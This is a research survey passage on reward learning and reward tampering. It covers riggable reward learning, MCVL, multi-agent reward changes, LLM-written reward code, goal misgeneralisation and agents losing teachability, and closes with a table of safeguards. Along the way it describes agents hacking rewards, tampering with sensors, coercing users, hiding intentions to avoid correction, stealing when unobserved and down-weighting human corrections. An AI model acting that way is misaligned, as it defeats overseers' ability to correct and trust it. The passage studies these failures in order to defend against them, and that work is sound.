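Reward learning is unriggable if every policy leads to the same learned reward function in expectation, and riggable otherwise. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, because the agent cannot expect to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction just by gathering evidence.

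Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore leads to the same optimal behaviour. The new process may need a larger set of possible worlds and different reward functions. Let B and D be the banker and doctor reward functions. When the parents' answers are independent, the constructed process assigns 1.5B − 0.5D to the world where both say "banker", 1.5D − 0.5B to the one where both say "doctor", and 0.5B + 0.5D to the two where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to say either, and the average of 1.5B − 0.5D and 0.5B + 0.5D is B, as in the original process.

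An unriggable process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin flip decides which side an agent plays at chess, and its reward function is supposed to favour that side. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 when its own side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half after the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

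Riggable learning can also lead an agent to choose an action that earns less than an alternative under every reward function it might learn, which Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty. Suppose the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then scores 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, while asking the father would give it 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker's reward function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's.

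They proved that an optimal policy never does this if the learning process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, the optimal policy does it under at least one relabelling, which substitutes other reward functions in a way that preserves weighted averages. A given riggable process may therefore cause no such loss, but another with the same structure will.

They also trained Q-learning agents on a grid version of the example, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, its reward function remained an equal mixture of the banker's and the doctor's, so it collected the banker's money and scored 4.9. The same behaviour earned −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. When only the mother would have said "banker", the agent walked to her before collecting the money, although she gave the same answer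 every time.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to fix a default policy and have the agent learn from what would have happened under it. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that somebody will put in an envelope an hour from now, it has an incentive to write that function itself. The incentive disappears if the agent must instead maximise the function that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on. In the grid, the default policy was to go to the mother. The agent using this remedy went straight to the correct goal whenever it could predict her answer, and earned 0.9 when both parents would have said "doctor". The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct by definition, so this comparison favoured their remedy.

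In their 2021 work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider this remedy and another, in which the agent treats the user's intended reward function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the rocks and diamonds grid, an agent that trusts this evidence visits the user as soon as possible. They warn that such an agent might also interrogate the user by force, or ignore a genuine correction because it wrongly considers it uninformative.

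### A filter on learning updates

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned current-reward evaluation into a practical training method called MCVL. Many algorithms store experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and learn from them repeatedly. MCVL treats each new experience as a possible change to what the agent values, and decides whether to store it.

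It does this by making two forecasts. It trains one copy of the agent for a set number of updates on the stored experiences alone, and another for the same number on those experiences plus the new one. It then runs both resulting policies for n steps from the same starting states and scores them with

$$\hat G=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\hat R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n\hat Q(s_n,a_n),$$

where R̂ is the live agent's present model of the reward and Q̂ is its present estimate of the later return. Both stay frozen during the comparison. If the policy trained with the new experience scores at least as well, MCVL stores the experience. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode. To save time, it runs this check only when the reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction.

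Opryshko and colleagues proved that if each of these scores is within ε of the policy's true expected return under the intended reward, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. For example, let ε be 1, and suppose that the true return would be 10 after training without an experience and 7 after training with it. The score without the experience is then at least 9 and the score with it is at most 8, so MCVL rejects the experience. The guarantee covers each decision separately, so small losses could add up, and nothing ensures that ε is small.

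The tests of MCVL used four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, with ten runs of each. In one grid, a switch changed the reward for rocks from −1 to 10, although the intended reward still favoured diamonds. In another, the agent was supposed to water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato. The control tasks included a robot arm that could earn a bonus of 50 by keeping its tip in a small region for 15 frames, and two walking robots with faults in their sensors. Ordinary learners hacked these rewards, while MCVL avoided the hacks and finished about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

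MCVL needs initial data without hacking, because otherwise the agent has no standard for rejecting it. For the grids, the researchers collected this data in versions without the flaw. For the control tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the bonus. In a grid where the agent had to move a box, MCVL with no initial training hacked as much as the ordinary learner, but 300 steps of initial training were enough for all ten runs to succeed. Much of the benefit comes from learning a reward model from clean data. When the researchers froze that model and removed the filter, the agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, though the filter mattered where the model contained errors.

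The forecasts also had to extend far enough ahead. Comparing the policy before and after a single update was unreliable, because the policy changed only once the agent's value estimates had come to favour the hack, and by then the agent also scored the hack highly. Current-reward evaluation works only if the agent applies it before its scoring standard has changed.

In the tomato grid, MCVL worked only when the scoring used a world model whose predictions the bucket could not distort. Most of the other tests scored the forecasts with the true dynamics of the environment, which a real robot would not have. Training on the control tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. MCVL would also accept a flaw already rewarded in the initial data, such as the bonus items in the boat race. It might reject a designer's legitimate correction if the new rewards led to behaviour that scored badly under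 the old ones.

### Rewards that other agents can see

All these tasks had a single agent. With several agents, an agent's reward function may not be private, as assumed so far, and current-reward evaluation can then favour changing that function. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. A visible change can also serve as a threat, as in a game of chicken, where two agents drive towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. The table gives one agent's payoffs.

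| | Partner swerves | Partner drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3 | 2 |
| Agent drives straight | 4 | 0 |

If neither agent knows what the other will do, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to swerve two-thirds of the time. Each then expects a payoff of about 2.67, and they crash in one game out of nine.

Suppose one agent changes its own reward function to include a bonus of 3 for driving straight, and its partner can see the change. The agent now values driving straight more than swerving whether its partner swerves (7 versus 3) or drives straight (3 versus 2), so it will drive straight either way. The partner's best response is to swerve and get 2 instead of 0. The agent then earns 4 by its original reward function. A realistic agent that foresaw this would add the bonus, even though it has no interest in the bonus itself.

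Current-reward evaluation also makes the threat more believable. Once the agent has the new reward function, it judges any further change by that function, so it has no reason to change back before the cars meet.

If both agents add the bonus, they crash and earn 0. If an agent hides its bonus, its partner still swerves two-thirds of the time, so driving straight is worth 2.67, no more than before. In general, an agent that already chooses its best action cannot gain from a hidden change to its reward, because the change affects only its own actions.

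Being able to change their rewards visibly can leave both agents worse off. Suppose both decide simultaneously whether to add the bonus, and play the original equilibrium if neither does. In the new symmetric equilibrium, each adds it 40% of the time. Their average payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.4, and the chance of a crash rises from 11% to 20%. If one agent can act first and the other sees the change before deciding, the first gets 4 and the second gets 2.

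Visible reward changes can also support cooperation. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. One agent moves first and the other responds. A selfish second agent always defects, so the first defects too and each gets 1. If the second agent visibly adds a bonus of 3 to its own reward for answering cooperation with cooperation, it values that response at 6 and defecting at 5. The first agent can then safely cooperate, and both get 3 in the original payoffs. The bonus works because it depends on what the partner does. An agent that instead values both agents' payoffs equally cooperates even with a defector, and gets 0.

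These examples require more than a published reward function. A trained policy can act without its reward function, so a partner that inspected only that function could not be sure how the agent would behave. The agent might also publish one function and learn from another.

### Visible and hidden preferences under selection

Economists have studied a similar problem in populations. In the indirect evolutionary approach, preferences determine how individuals behave, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Preferences correspond to internal rewards, and material payoffs to the standard for selecting among them.

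Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, analysed randomly matched pairs of players who see each other's preferences always, never or with some probability in between. When preferences are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning roughly that the population could not earn more by playing differently. When they are never visible, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game with its material payoffs.

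The prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters whether agents can see each other's preferences. Suppose a few newcomers enter a population of defectors, and prefer to cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else. If preferences are visible, a newcomer earns 3 when it meets another newcomer and 1 otherwise, while defectors always earn 1, so the newcomers spread. If preferences are hidden, newcomers cannot recognise one another. Those that cooperate earn 0 against defectors, and those that defect gain no advantage over them.

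In chicken, when agents can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if its average payoff is 3, the highest the game allows. If all agents threaten to drive straight, they get 0, so a threat that benefits one agent no longer does so once every agent copies it.

When preferences are hidden, every strict equilibrium (one in which any player who deviates alone does worse) is stable. In the stag hunt, this includes both players hunting hare, though both would earn more if both hunted stag. Dekel and colleagues found that such inefficient equilibria may stop being stable if there is even a slight chance that players see each other's preferences. Their other conclusions about outcomes in which players do not randomise still hold when preferences are almost always visible or almost always hidden.

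Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) reached a related result for selfish preferences in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*. Selfish preferences are stable in a wide range of settings when nobody can see anyone else's preferences. But if preferences are visible and individuals interact in small groups drawn from the population, preferences that take account of others' payoffs can displace selfish ones.

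Hidden preferences need not be selfish if similar individuals tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that selection then favours a mixture of selfishness and morality, where the moral goal is to do what would give the best payoff if everyone did the same. The strength of the tendency for similar individuals to meet determines κ, the weight on this goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − κ) + κ, so it cooperates when κ is above a half. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 3κ and defecting at 1, so it cooperates when κ is above a third. These thresholds match the shares of like-with-like pairings that cooperators needed to out-earn defectors.

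Wang and colleagues' experiments with evolved reward networks broadly fit these results. Their agents could not see one another's reward networks, and individual networks worked well only when the researchers grouped agents by cooperativeness.

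## Whether designers keep control of learned rewards

Designers who let a reward function change do not automatically lose control of their agents. Whether they keep it depends on four questions:

- Who sets the standard for keeping a change to the reward?
- Can people read the reward function well enough to tell what it encourages?
- Can they refuse a change, or reverse it later?
- Does the trained policy pursue the reward at all?

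Designers can keep some kinds of control over learned rewards and lose others. LIIR's designers set the team's return as the standard, but the individual rewards come from neural networks that are hard to read. In Bailey's simulation, anyone can read the seven reward coefficients, but survival determines which values spread. A researcher can usually reverse a change in a simulation by restoring a saved copy, but if robots from two companies have a binding reward exchange, one company may be unable to end it without the other's agreement.

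### A fixed standard above a changing reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that people can steer agents whose rewards keep changing. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long periods of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results such as heart rate, exam marks or carbon dioxide levels. No single measurement captures everything a user wants. They therefore propose a reward function, perhaps a neural network, that combines measurements to suit the user's goal and changes in response to the user's feedback. In symbols, training involves two nested problems:

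$$\pi_\eta=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\eta(x_t)\right],\qquad \eta^*=\arg\max_{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[U]$$

Here x_t stands for the measurements at step t, η for the parameters of the reward function, and U for the user's satisfaction. This is the optimal reward problem with the user's satisfaction as the designer's objective.

Suppose an agent manages a user's fitness, and its reward is a weighted sum of daily steps (in thousands) and hours of sleep. The last two columns give each plan's reward under two choices of weights, with the weight on steps first.

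| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A daily walk and a regular bedtime | 10 | 8 | 18 | 58 |
| Hard training late into the night | 25 | 5 | 30 | 55 |
| Strapping the step counter to a paint shaker | 50 | 8 | 58 | 98 |

If the agent can think of only the first two plans, equal weights lead it to recommend hard training. The exhausted user complains, the weight on sleep rises to 6, and the agent recommends the walk. Silver and Sutton describe this kind of correction when they write that signs of human concern could change a paperclip-making agent's reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

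The paint shaker example comes from Byrnes (2025), *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes thinks the proposal would fail because no choice of weights gives the agent a reason to recommend the walk. If steps have a positive weight, the agent prefers the shaker, which records more steps for the same amount of sleep. If the weight is zero, it has no reason to prefer the walk, and if the weight is negative, it would rather the user stayed in bed. Byrnes makes the same objection to a reward function with 100 adjustable weights. If every setting leads a capable agent to behave dangerously, a clever method for choosing between settings doesn't help.

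Adding heart rate to the reward would expose the shaker, but the agent could then tamper with the heart monitor. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that human feedback could also serve as the agent's single overall reward. Byrnes replies that the agent could then score well by forcing the user to give good feedback.

Developers currently deal with such flaws by switching the agent off, editing its reward and retraining it. Byrnes expects this to stop working once agents can foresee it, because a capable agent would plan around the correction, perhaps by hiding its intentions. Everitt and colleagues' analysis suggests whether an agent does this depends on its design, since an agent that ignores future changes to its reward has no reason to prevent them. But Silver and Sutton want agents that plan over months or years, and such agents seem more likely to take a coming correction into account.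 Byrnes also considers limiting the reward to short periods, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. This would reduce the agent's motive to seize control, but it would give up the long-term planning that makes Silver and Sutton's proposal attractive.

Silver said in a podcast that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change its mixture of reward signals once people became distressed. He did not claim to have the answers and said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes objected that an agent could also reduce signs of distress by coercing or altering people. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable agents. Byrnes answered that ordinary debugging would probably fix the cheating in current language models, but that his argument was about later systems in which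 reinforcement learning plays a much larger part.

Neither side offers an experiment. Research on optimal rewards supports Silver and Sutton's claim that a fixed objective can guide a flexible reward, but the scores in that research were mostly ones that agents could raise only by doing the task, such as worms eaten. An agent that talks to its user every day can influence the user's satisfaction in ways other than doing its task, which makes the reward learning riggable.

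### Rewards written as code

Several researchers have used language models to write reward functions as code, which people can read and reject. The model that writes the reward is never one of the agents that learn from it, so the results provide little evidence about what an agent would do if it could write its own reward.

Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, had a language model write one reward program for a whole family of cooperative tasks. The model could read the environment's code, analyse recordings of play and try out draft rewards in full training runs. It could not change the learning algorithm or the rule for choosing the final program. It wrote six candidates for each family, and the rule chose the one with the highest score:

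$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{a_k-b_k}{\max(1,\,|b_k|)}$$

Here n is the number of development scenarios, a_k is the task result in scenario k after training with the program, and b_k is the result with the game's default reward. Raising a return from 100 to 150 counts as 0.5, and raising a win rate from 0.3 to 0.9 counts as 0.6. The score does not include the program's own rewards.

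Urgun then froze the chosen program and used it to train new policies in scenarios hidden from the language model. The table gives win rates in two simulated battles, one with 10 marines against 11 and one between teams of ten units with random types and positions. "Fixed reports" means the language model saw only standard training statistics. The "reflection" method, based on an earlier single-agent system called Eureka, used similar statistics to repeatedly revise the best reward so far.

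| Reward | 10 against 11 | Random teams of ten | Mean | Requests to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% | None |
| Reflection | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 18 |
| Fixed reports | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 18 |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% | 155 |

In two unseen layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, GARDEN's reward raised task returns by 58.2% and 52.5% over the default. Each figure averages ten training runs, but Urgun ran only one search per method, so another search might rank the methods differently. GARDEN also used over eight times as many language-model requests as the other methods, which could explain some of its advantage. Urgun had already examined one of the two battles in pilot experiments.

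GARDEN gives designers strong control over the reward. They set the standard, they can read the program, and they recorded a hash of it, a short code that reveals any later alteration. But the frozen program can't adapt, so it can become outdated if conditions change, as the bonus for giving way did in the widened corridor.

Readable code makes it easier to see what a revision changed. In a battle of five units against six, agents using the language model's first draft of the reward code won 22 of 256 games. The model used the combat records to identify missed chances to fire, then removed the penalties for individual deaths and revised several other terms. Agents using the next draft won 238 games. Because several terms changed at once, comparing the two programs does not show which change mattered.

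In another example, from *CRAFT*, two robot arms had to lift a pot and keep it level. Under an early reward, the pot never rose the required 5 centimetres. A language model that can also interpret images analysed graphs of each reward component and flagged the balance reward as too strong relative to the lifting reward. The new reward program raised the weight on lifting from 80 to 200, halved the weight on balance, and used the pot's height instead of its square. If the program measured height in metres, the lifting reward at the target rose from 0.2 (80 × 0.05²) to 10 (200 × 0.05). The arms then lifted the pot.

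CRAFT divides each task into stages with separate rewards, and each stage starts with the policy from the previous stage. The table gives average success rates for the best three of five trials. In Gate, two four-legged robots pass through a narrow gap, and in Seesaw, one robot balances a seesaw while the other climbs it.

| Method | Gate | Seesaw | Lifting a pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 78% | 59% | 95% |
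| CRAFT's final rewards without the stages | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| Eureka | 83% | 15% | 41% |

Reading the final reward is not always enough to predict the result. In the second row, the same final reward led to good policies after staged training but mostly to failure without it. A fixed standard can also miss unwanted behavior. In the Eureka row, the search chose rewards by success rate, which did not measure how the arms moved, and its best policy lifted the pot with unnatural joint positions that would be hard to reproduce on a real robot.

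CRAFT uses a vision-language model, instead of a fixed score, to judge whether a policy has completed each stage. In a check on 35 recordings of the final tasks, the model rejected five of the 12 successes and accepted none of the 23 failures. Because the check included so few failures, the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as about 12%. The check did not cover the intermediate stages, which had no common measure of success.

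Automated checks can also reject rewards. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026), a language model wrote four candidate reward programs in each of two rounds. The checks removed any program that failed to accept the right inputs, gave different outputs for the same inputs, or produced rewards outside set limits. The researchers chose among the rest by task return alone.

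| Overcooked layout | Return with the default reward | Return after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 381 |

They report that deliveries in Coordination Ring rose almost twelvefold, from 0.15 to 7.65 per episode, but that is a 51-fold rise. The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, because a return of 13 at 20 points per delivery implies 0.65 deliveries, which would fit the twelvefold claim.

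Urgun and Gungor state that choosing by task return prevents reward hacking, but they did not test this with a deliberately flawed reward. Their checks catch broken programs but not bad incentives. Suppose a program's reward is limited to 1 per step and given a weight of 0.5. Over a 200-step episode, a cook could earn 100 for standing by the stove, as much as for five deliveries, and the program would still pass every check. The researchers would reject it only if the resulting policies delivered less food than those trained with another candidate, and they would not notice any harm that the delivery count doesn't measure.

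### Does reward engineering end?

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) predict that designing rewards by hand for groups of agents will become obsolete. People would describe what they want in ordinary language, and language models would turn the description into rewards and revise them as the agents learn. Su and colleagues argue that words preserve more of a person's intention than numbers do, that language models can adapt rewards quickly, and that goals stated in words are easier for people to check.

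Most of their evidence concerns single agents. For example, they cite Eureka, in which a language model wrote better rewards than human experts for 83% of 29 robotics tasks. They acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are limited. GARDEN and the study by Urgun and Gungor now provide some such demonstrations, but only in two kinds of game.

People still did much of the engineering in those studies. Urgun had to choose the task score, the weight on the generated reward, the development scenarios and the selection formula. The language model generated the intermediate rewards, but people still had to express success as a number. That is easy for battles won or dishes delivered, but much harder for a goal such as "work together smoothly".

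A readable description can also leave the reward unclear. Suppose an operator asks for "fast deliveries without collisions", and a shortcut lets a robot deliver two more parcels an hour but causes one collision. If the program gives 1 per parcel and −1 per collision, the shortcut gains 1. If it gives −10 per collision, the shortcut loses 8. Both programs fit the request, but the first trains the robot to take the shortcut and the second trains it not to. The operator can find out which program the robot has only by reading the code or watching the robot. Su and colleagues accept that ambiguity is a problem and that language models can write plausible but unsafe rewards. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects reward-specification failures to return in future systems because programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language. A language model could help translate a request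 into code, but the designers would then have to trust its translation.

The claim about quick adaptation also needs better evidence. Both GARDEN and the system by Urgun and Gungor train new policies from scratch for each reward, so they do not test rewards that change while agents learn. Su and colleagues warn that frequent changes may destabilise learning. They propose five experiments, including one in which 60 people would try to predict agents' behaviour from either a short program or a two-sentence description. This experiment would test readability directly, but they have not reported running any of the five.

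For safety-critical uses, Su and colleagues suggest that a person should approve each change to the reward. This is practical for GARDEN because it produces one program for a family of tasks. LIIR adjusts its reward networks after every policy update, so people could realistically approve only occasional summaries or limits on how much the networks can change.

### What the trained policy pursues

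Neural networks are the hardest kind of reward to inspect. The evolved reward networks from the Cleanup and Harvest experiments had just two hidden units, yet the researchers could explain only tentatively what the networks encouraged. Silver and Sutton also suggest a neural network for their reward function, and they acknowledge that agents that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

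A readable reward can still be a poor guide to what an agent is trying to do. Many agents learn a value function, an estimate of future reward, and use it to judge their plans. Byrnes points out that the value function and the reward may agree throughout training and diverge in a new situation, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose all the parcels in training come in blue crates, and a delivery robot comes to value moving blue crates. In a building where the blue crates hold rubbish, it may carry rubbish to people's desks. The reward function would correctly give the robot nothing for these trips. Further training could correct the value function, but only after the robot had acted. Byrnes notes that this would be too late for some plans, such as copying the agent to another computer or editing its reward function.

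Langosco and colleagues reported goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent in a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

Byrnes considers people the clearest example. Taking an addictive drug would be rewarding, but many people avoid it because they do not want to become addicted. Some go further and change their own reward to match their values, as when a person with an alcohol problem takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Most people would approve of this choice, but an agent that did the same could be a problem for its designer, because it might alter its reward function to protect a goal it had learned by mistake.

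Alex Turner argued more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, as in the REINFORCE update, but that the trained agent need not have reward as a goal or even represent it. Amato's point that a policy does not take reward as an input fits this view. Chelărescu's experiment also fits it, because an agent kept pulling the lever after its partner had withdrawn the incentive, but slow unlearning is enough to explain that behavior.

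Turner's argument makes wireheading seem less inevitable, because an agent that learned to deliver parcels may not pursue the reward that trained it. It also implies that designers have less control through the reward, since checking the reward function does not check the agent's goals. The argument does not rule out reward-seeking. Africa and Ting's models learned to inflate their grades when doing so increased their reward, and an agent that plans with an explicit model of its reward chooses actions for the reward they bring.

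In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes a dilemma about when to stop training. Continued training fits an agent's motives ever more closely to the reward, including its mistakes, which encourages reward hacking. If training stops early, the agent may keep goals that match the reward only in familiar situations. Byrnes thinks stopping all such learning at a set time is too crude and has no general solution. If the reward changes during training, the policy may also retain goals it learned from an earlier version.

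Another weakness of reward functions that depend only on visible behaviour is that a penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a robot gains 2 by stealing, and its designers catch it one time in ten and subtract 10. Stealing is worth 2 − 1 = 1 on average, so the robot learns to steal. If it can tell when nobody is watching, it learns to steal only then, and keeps the full 2. Byrnes predicts that this pattern will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. The arithmetic supports only the first step of that argument, that agents learn to break rules when they are unlikely to be caught.

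### Whether agents can still learn from correction

To correct an agent, designers need access to its reward function, and the agent must still be able to learn from the correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call an agent teachable if it can still take in new human information after any sequence of permitted self-modifications. They warn that an agent could lose this ability while passing every current test of its behaviour.

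Their argument builds on what Wang and others had earlier called the utility–learning tension, the idea that a modification can improve an agent's performance now and remove the conditions for reliable learning later. One such condition is a limit on how many different rules the agent could adopt. Suppose it chooses among K rules after seeing m independent corrections. A standard result guarantees with probability 1 − δ that every rule's error rate on those corrections is within ε of its true error rate if

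$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a thousand rules require 530 corrections and a million require 876. If the agent can add rules without limit, no fixed number of corrections is enough for this guarantee. Wang and colleagues worry that such an agent could treat each correction as a special case and comply only in the situations its designers had corrected.

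Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, because the bound covers the worst case and large neural networks often generalise well from far fewer examples than such bounds require. The tension is therefore a possible drawback of self-modification, but it does not prove that self-improving agents become impossible to correct. Wang and colleagues support their argument with a small synthetic study in which corrections became less effective while visible competence stayed nearly the same. They do not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

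They also describe a simpler way for an agent to lose teachability. An agent that learns from both task reward and human correction, and can change the weight it gives to each, may reduce the weight of corrections if they tend to lower its task reward. After it halves that weight ten times, a correction that once moved a parameter by 0.1 moves it by about 0.0001. Ordinary performance tests don't detect this change because the agent continues to improve at its task.

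Most systems that change their rewards during training cannot do this, because their designers fix the learning algorithm. But a growing reward can have a similar effect. A penalty of 1 stops a robot from blocking a corridor if its internal bonus for doing so is 0.5, but not if the bonus has grown to 5. Limits on the size of learned rewards, like those in Urgun and Gungor's checks, help keep penalties effective.

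*CRAFT* reports a practical problem with relearning: a policy carried over from one stage could stay too close to its old behaviour when the reward changed. The researchers therefore restored the policy's initial tendency to explore and replaced the network that estimated returns, while keeping the policy's skills. They could do this because they, not the agents, controlled the learning process. For agents that control more of their own learning, Wang and colleagues propose reserving some capacity for future corrections and testing how strongly a batch of corrections still changes the agent.

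### Safeguards

The safeguards in the table address different failures, so designers would usually need several of them.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing rewards by a fixed task score | Rewards that grow without better results | Higher task scores in Urgun and Urgun and Gungor | Harm that the score leaves out |
| Freezing the chosen reward | Later drift or tampering | Urgun's frozen programs worked in four unseen scenarios | No adaptation when conditions change |
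| Writing the reward as code | Hidden incentives | Models diagnosed and repaired failed rewards in Urgun and *CRAFT* | Nobody tested whether people could predict behaviour from the code |
| Automatic checks and limits on size | Broken programs and extreme rewards | Urgun and Gungor used them but did not test their effect | Valid programs with bad incentives |
| Potential-based shaping | Changes to the best policies | Mathematical proof | Cannot make cooperation an equilibrium |
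| Separate grading | Agents inflating their own scores | Experiments with small language models | Biases in the grader |
| Filtering learning updates | Learning from tampered rewards | Seven simulated tasks | Needs clean initial data and may block legitimate corrections |
| Unriggable reward learning | Agents steering what they learn to want | Proofs and a grid experiment | Can still permit unsafe behaviour |
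| Binding agreements | One agent withdrawing a promised incentive | Mostly theory | Needs outside enforcement |
| Human approval of changes | Unwanted rewards taking effect | A proposal by Su and colleagues, not yet tested | Too slow for continuous updates |
| Testing policies in altered situations | Goals that match the reward only in training | Moving the coin exposed the wrong goal | Situations that nobody thought to test |
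| Testing the response to corrections | Unnoticed loss of the ability to learn | A small synthetic study by Wang and colleagues | No confirmation in deployed systems |
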